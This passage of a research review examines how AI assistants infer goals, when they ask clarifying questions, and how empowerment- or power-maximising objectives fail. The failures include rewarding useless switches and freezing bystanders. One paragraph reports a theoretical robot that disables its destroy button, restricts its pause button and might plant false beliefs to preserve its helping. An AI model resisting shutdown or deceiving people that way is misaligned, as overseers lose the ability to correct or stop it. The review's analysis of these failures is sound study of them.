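Zhang and colleagues warn that a helper can incur large penalties by committing early to the wrong goal. In their household test, though, a helper that pursued random goals slowed the person down by only 2.2%. Guessing makes most sense when, as in that test, wrong help does little harm compared with the benefit of right help. A helper that put away a pan someone was about to use, or threw out food they needed, could do more damage.

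Twelve people then did household tasks in the same simulation. MindZero made them 19.7% faster on average and Gemini 3 Flash 23.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. The untrained small model made them 2.6% faster. These results show that inferring goals can help real people without their asking. But the study didn't test a helper that ignored the goal, and one that just cleared obstacles or moved commonly used items closer might have provided some of the same benefit.

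### When is a question worth asking?

An assistant that is unsure can also ask. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends Good's argument to cases where gathering evidence is a burden. Under its rule, the assistant should ask only if the expected benefit of acting on the answer, compared with acting now, outweighs the burden of asking.

Asking the person is better than both the structural proxy and guessing when the question reduces the value of the help by less than the gap between perfect help and the better of those two options. The robot can hold both doors half open, for a value of 0.8, or fully open the door the person wants, for a value of 1. If both doors are equally likely, asking is worthwhile when it reduces the value by less than 0.2. If the person's steps already make one door 90% likely, the reduction has to be less than 0.1. This assumes that the person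 knows the answer and gives it correctly.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point each, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. The table compares an agent using the rule with the best alternative at each cost. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold. The researchers chose the best setting for each cost afterwards.

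| Cost per question | With the rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

If its probabilities were correct, an agent using the rule would do at least as well on average as one that never asks. The last row therefore suggests that the model misjudged how much it would learn. Its stated confidence was indeed less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

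The burden that questions place on users helps explain why Empower's designers wanted to avoid them. Their assistant made a suggestion about every four seconds, and asking a question every time it was unsure would have made it unusable. An agent about to work alone for an hour can ask one question at the start without bothering the user much.

The assistant has to ask early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it partway through the task. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

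| Task and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 90% | Told from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Short tool tasks, input data | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, input data | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On short tasks, learning the goal early recovered almost all of the loss, while learning it halfway through hardly helped. On some tasks, agents that got information after the midpoint did worse than if they had never asked. The paper's abstract states this as a general result, but on code repair even very late information helped. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

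On their own, the models Gulati and colleagues tested asked clarifying questions too late or not at all. On a set of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models are now old, but the newer ones Huang and colleagues tested also rarely asked. With three of the four harnesses, they asked in about one in ten of the runs with unclear requests.

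Telling a model to ask more isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), an agent that wrote database queries could ask roughly ten questions per request. On average, 4.8 addressed a real ambiguity, 2.9 concerned something unimportant, and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) argues that questions about a software task should be relevant to success and answerable by a typical user.

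Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and acting 83.95% of the time. None of these studies compared asking with a structural proxy, so the evidence that questions can beat both approaches comes from the calculation above and from comparisons with agents that guess.

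Questions also help much more with some kinds of missing information than others. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every question their agents asked had led to a complete request, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent can tell that a request has no goal, but nothing in the request shows that a rule was left out. A fixed requirement to get approval before opening protected data would apply whether or not the agent noticed anything missing, though a designer would still have to decide which data to protect.

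## What goes wrong when an assistant maximises someone's options?

An approval rule leaves a decision with the person, whereas an assistant that maximises their options changes the world around them to raise a score. The score counts every difference the person can make, whether or not they care about it, so even an assistant that computes the score perfectly can give someone a lot of influence but nothing they want. The assistant may also obstruct people who have good reasons to give up options, or get in the way of others who share the same space.

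### A board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with a small example. A person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms and wants to enter one of them. There is also a board of seven switches that do nothing except change position. At each of three steps, the person can head for a room, flip a switch or wait. The robot can either open the rooms and freeze the switches, or block the rooms and make the switches work.

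The paper measures empowerment over everything that happens in the three steps, not only the final state. Nothing here depends on chance, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different histories the person can produce. When the switches work, the person can flip one of the seven switches at each step or do something that has no effect, which gives eight distinguishable choices. Three steps give 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. When the rooms are open, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hub, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will therefore block the rooms.

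The assistant makes the same choice if it counts only final states, as in the example with four doors. In three steps the person can produce 64 arrangements of the switches (6 bits), but with the rooms open they can end up in only five places (2.32 bits).

A longer horizon makes the problem worse. Over ten steps, the working switches score 30 bits and the open rooms about 5.4. Every extra step allows another flip, while a person who has entered a room has no more choices to make. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies. Most environments contain far more detail than anyone has goals about, and all of it can add to the score.

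Effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual behaviour, can avoid this mistake. If the person keeps heading for their room while the robot blocks it, their actions change nothing and carry no information. If the rooms are open and all four goals are equally likely, their actions carry 2 bits of information, so a robot maximising effective empowerment would open the rooms.

But someone who can't get through a door will probably try something else. Under the Boltzmann model, a person with no useful action chooses at random from all 12 available actions, so they flip a switch 58% of the time. Their actions then carry about 7.9 bits over the three steps, and blocking the rooms is again the better choice for the robot.

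| Score | Switches work, rooms blocked | Rooms open, switches frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, counting histories | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment, counting final states | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Effective empowerment, person always heads for their room | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Effective empowerment, person acts at random if nothing helps | 7.9 bits | 2 bits |
| People who reach the room they want | 0% | 100% |

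The theorem linking effective empowerment to reward doesn't rule this out. It assumes that people are equally likely to value every state, so for it to apply here, they would have to care about the positions of the switches as much as about the rooms.

### Plenty of information, no success

An assistant can give people influence over the things they care about and still fail them. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has one of two goals, and an interface achieves it 90% of the time. Otherwise it fails in the same way whichever goal the person has. Anyone who sees the outcome gains 0.9 bits of information about the goal. Rewiring the interface so that each goal produces the other's outcome leaves this figure unchanged, but the person's success rate falls from 90% to zero.

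The proof holds for any number of goals. Reassigning the outcomes among the goals doesn't change how much the outcomes reveal, so a score based only on that information can't guarantee any success.

People can often adapt to such a swap, as they did with the reversed mouse in Reddy and colleagues' cursor study. The danger is greater when they never see the result. For example, someone who donates through an assistant might never learn that it sent the money to the wrong charity.

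A designer could look for this problem in records of use by comparing how often people get the goal they pursued with how often they would get it by chance. With this interface, people would get their goal 45% of the time by chance, but they get it 90% of the time with the working version and never with the swapped version. The check requires knowing which goal each person was pursuing, which an options score was supposed to make unnecessary. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise using the check only for monitoring, because a system rewarded for its own measurements would corrupt them.

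### When people want fewer options

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that an empowering assistant may oppose goals that limit what a person can do later. A family can travel to far fewer places on holiday after having a child, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

The assistant may just need to look further ahead. The online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that health, knowledge and wealth help with nearly every long-term goal, so an AI can serve people by empowering them, even without a detailed model of their values. It describes a test from *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, in which a helper with a short planning horizon blocked another agent from entering a tunnel because the agent would have few places to go inside it. With a longer horizon,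 the helper moved aside and let the agent reach a large reward at the far end.

A longer horizon can also justify some restrictions. A gate at the top of the stairs takes away an option now, but it may prevent a fall that would take away many more. The assistant will miss this benefit if it models the person as someone who never makes mistakes and so never falls.

Looking further ahead won't help with everything, because people often have to use up options to get what they want. Someone with savings could use the money in many ways, and spending it on a wedding leaves them fewer options. An assistant that maximised only distant options would always favour saving.

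The essay accepts that empowerment can't be the only human value, and names sexual attraction, love and altruism as the main exceptions. It adds that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change, so building them into an AI permanently could be disastrous. That is a reason not to lock in today's values for the distant future, but it doesn't address the needs of people who hold those values now, such as a couple who want a child this year.

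A fuller description of states could make parenthood look less limiting by counting things that only parents can do. Suppose a couple can choose from 20 holiday destinations, or 4.32 bits. With a child they can choose from only five, or 2.32 bits. If the description also records which of eight activities they choose for the child, they have 40 combinations, or 5.32 bits. The assistant would no longer discourage them from having a child, but it would also encourage couples who don't want one. No description works both for couples who want a child and for those who don't, because the score doesn't depend on what they want.

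A person can also have many options without making a choice of their own, and a robot that counts reachable states would not detect the difference. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) draws on the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit's account of decisions that transform a person, often can't be undone, and leave them aware of the life they didn't take. People can make such a decision deliberately or drift into it. Ji argues that AI can cause drift even when there are plenty of options, by ranking the paths and making one look like the sensible choice.

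Decisions like these are hard for goal inference too. Ji cites the philosopher Paul's argument that people can't fully judge some experiences in advance, because those experiences change what they value. An assistant that correctly inferred a couple's present preferences might still be wrong about how they would feel as parents. The assistant could leave the decision to the couple and help with whatever they choose, though the way it presents the choice may influence them.

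### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power as log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over a list of possible goals instead of reachable states. C(g), the person's discounted chance of attaining goal g, is 1 if they have already attained it. Otherwise it is γ times the average value of C(g) at the next step, where γ is slightly below 1. They derive this form from axioms, one of which is that power increases when the more attainable of two goals becomes more likely at the expense of the less attainable one. This axiom requires ζ to be greater than 1, and they favour ζ = 2. Four goals with a 0.5 chance each then give the same power as one certain goal, since 4 × 0.5² = 1.

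The measure fixes the problem in the switch-board example. If the list contains the four rooms and we ignore delay, opening the rooms makes every C(g) equal to 1, so the person has 2 bits of power. Blocking them makes every C(g) zero, which gives the lowest possible score. The switches don't affect the score because no goal involves them.

The fix depends entirely on the list of goals, which may split one goal into many or leave others out. Heitzig and Potham consider avoiding the list by treating every state as a possible goal, but on the switch board that would bring the problem back. In three steps, a competent person could reach 64 states when the switches work and five states when the rooms are open, so the scores would again be about 6 and 2.32 bits. If a separate list is kept, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this kind of power could manipulate which goals are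 on it.

Using the robot's model of how people pursue each goal makes the measure more realistic, because too many options can overwhelm someone. For example, a person might make Boltzmann choices with β = 3, where the option they want is worth 1 and every other option is worth 0. The table shows the scores for three menus, with ζ = 2.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one they want | Empowerment | Power |
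|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 2.32 bits | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 bits | 1.51 bits |

A robot that maximises empowerment would offer as many options as it could, while one that maximises power would offer about 19. But if it wrongly assumed a β of 1, it would offer only two.

This robot would also help people make irreversible choices if the right goals were on its list. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who wants one of two irreversible actions and gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time. When γ is 0.99, C(g) is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation, and slightly less than 0.96 if it asks for two. The robot therefore asks once and then obeys. If having a child were one of the goals, a couple's assistant might check that they were sure and then help.

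The result assumes that the robot's objective counts only the person's present power. If it also counted their later power, the robot would have a reason to keep asking, because the person can no longer choose once it obeys.

A robot that maximises people's power can also resist their control. Heitzig and Potham describe one that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It usually disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently end the robot's help. In an example where a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot leaves the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it less than about once in 11 steps. Heitzig and Potham add that such a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to attain.

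### What happens to bystanders?

An assistant can empower one person by taking options away from another. Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps counting for less. D is positive if the bystander has less influence with the trained assistant. The reference assistant acts at random, so D doesn't compare the trained assistant with having no assistant.

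To estimate the bystander's influence at a given moment, the program tries each of the bystander's possible moves many times. Each time, it simulates two more steps in which everyone acts at random, then records where the bystander ends up. The more the final position depends on the first move, the higher the estimated influence.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a 5-by-5 grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. A user and a bystander each took the shortest path to a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The assistant's reward was based on either the user's empowerment or the user's progress toward the goal, and neither took the bystander into account. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence.

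| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly in two of the three conditions, most of all when the assistant could freeze the bystander. The exception was when the assistant had a body and could move only nearby boxes.

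These percentages count any decrease in bystanders' influence, so they don't show how much influence bystanders lost. If an assistant affected bystanders only by chance, we would expect a decrease in about half of the layouts, so rates between 43% and 61% are weak evidence of systematic harm, while the 96% is clear evidence. The rates of 27% and 31% suggest that bystanders often benefited when the assistant empowered the user, perhaps because both could use the paths it cleared.

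Yang and colleagues think the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's progress. The method for estimating the user's empowerment assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the empowerment-maximising assistant expected those movements and had less reason to stop them. If this explanation is right, the low rate of 27% depends on that assumption, and an assistant that predicted the bystander's actual path might have more reason to freeze them.

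Better inference would probably not have prevented the harm. According to the paper's appendix, an assistant trained to help the user reach the goal could see what that goal was. Its treatment of the bystander therefore came from pursuing that goal without regard for anyone else, not from misjudging it.

Maximising the user's empowerment seriously harmed the bystander in some layouts. In one, an assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and an assistant that could have moved the box didn't do so. Yang and colleagues picked these examples from the layouts with the most disempowerment, so the examples don't show how often such harm happens.

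Yang and colleagues also tested 110 layouts in which an agent had to pick up a key before entering its goal. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96%). So the low rates in the random layouts don't mean that this objective is generally safe for bystanders.

### Weighing many people's power

One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues found that, compared with maximising only the user's empowerment, this raised the bystander's in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached goals significantly more often and the user significantly less often. Some loss to the user is hard to avoid when two people need the same space, and a designer has to decide how much is acceptable.

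Maximising the plain sum of the user's and a bystander's empowerment can still leave the bystander with no choice. If the user has eight options and the bystander has two, their empowerment adds up to 3 + 1 = 4 bits. If the assistant gives the user 16 options and leaves the bystander with one, the total is 4 + 0 = 4 bits, so the assistant would be indifferent between the two outcomes.

Heitzig and Potham propose a total that gives more weight to people with little power:

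P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where I is each person's power in bits, the sum covers everyone affected, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. In the same example, if the options are goals that each person can attain with certainty and ξ is 1, P is 0.68 when the bystander has two options and −0.09 when they have one. A robot maximising P would leave the bystander their choice.

Heitzig and Potham prove a stronger result for people who each have 1 bit of power. If a robot takes away one person's last bit, it can't make up for the loss by giving up to 2^ξ − 1 others more power, however much they gain. When ξ is 1, this protects the person against gains to one other person but not to two. If two others each gain enough power to attain more than four goals for certain, P goes up even though someone has lost their last choice. Protecting the person against gains to a thousand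 others requires ξ to be about 10. Whoever sets ξ has to answer the moral question of how much one person's last choice should count against benefits to many others.

Comparisons of people's power also depend on which goals the designer lists for each person. Suppose a bystander can enter only one room, but the designer has listed each of the room's ten chairs as a separate goal. The bystander then appears to have 3.32 bits of power instead of none. With ξ at 1, their term in the sum falls from 1 to 0.1, so the robot has much less reason to help them. The robot would also need a suitable list and a model of behaviour for everyone it might affect, including people it has never met. Yang and colleagues note a similar problem with their own sum, because it requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take.

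Heitzig and Potham also suggest using people's total power as a limit instead of maximising it. The assistant would infer and pursue the user's goal but reject actions expected to reduce total power in the long run. It could still clear the user's path, but it could freeze a bystander only if, under the formula, the user's gain made up for the bystander's loss. Heitzig and Potham's results are theoretical, and they have left experiments to a later paper.
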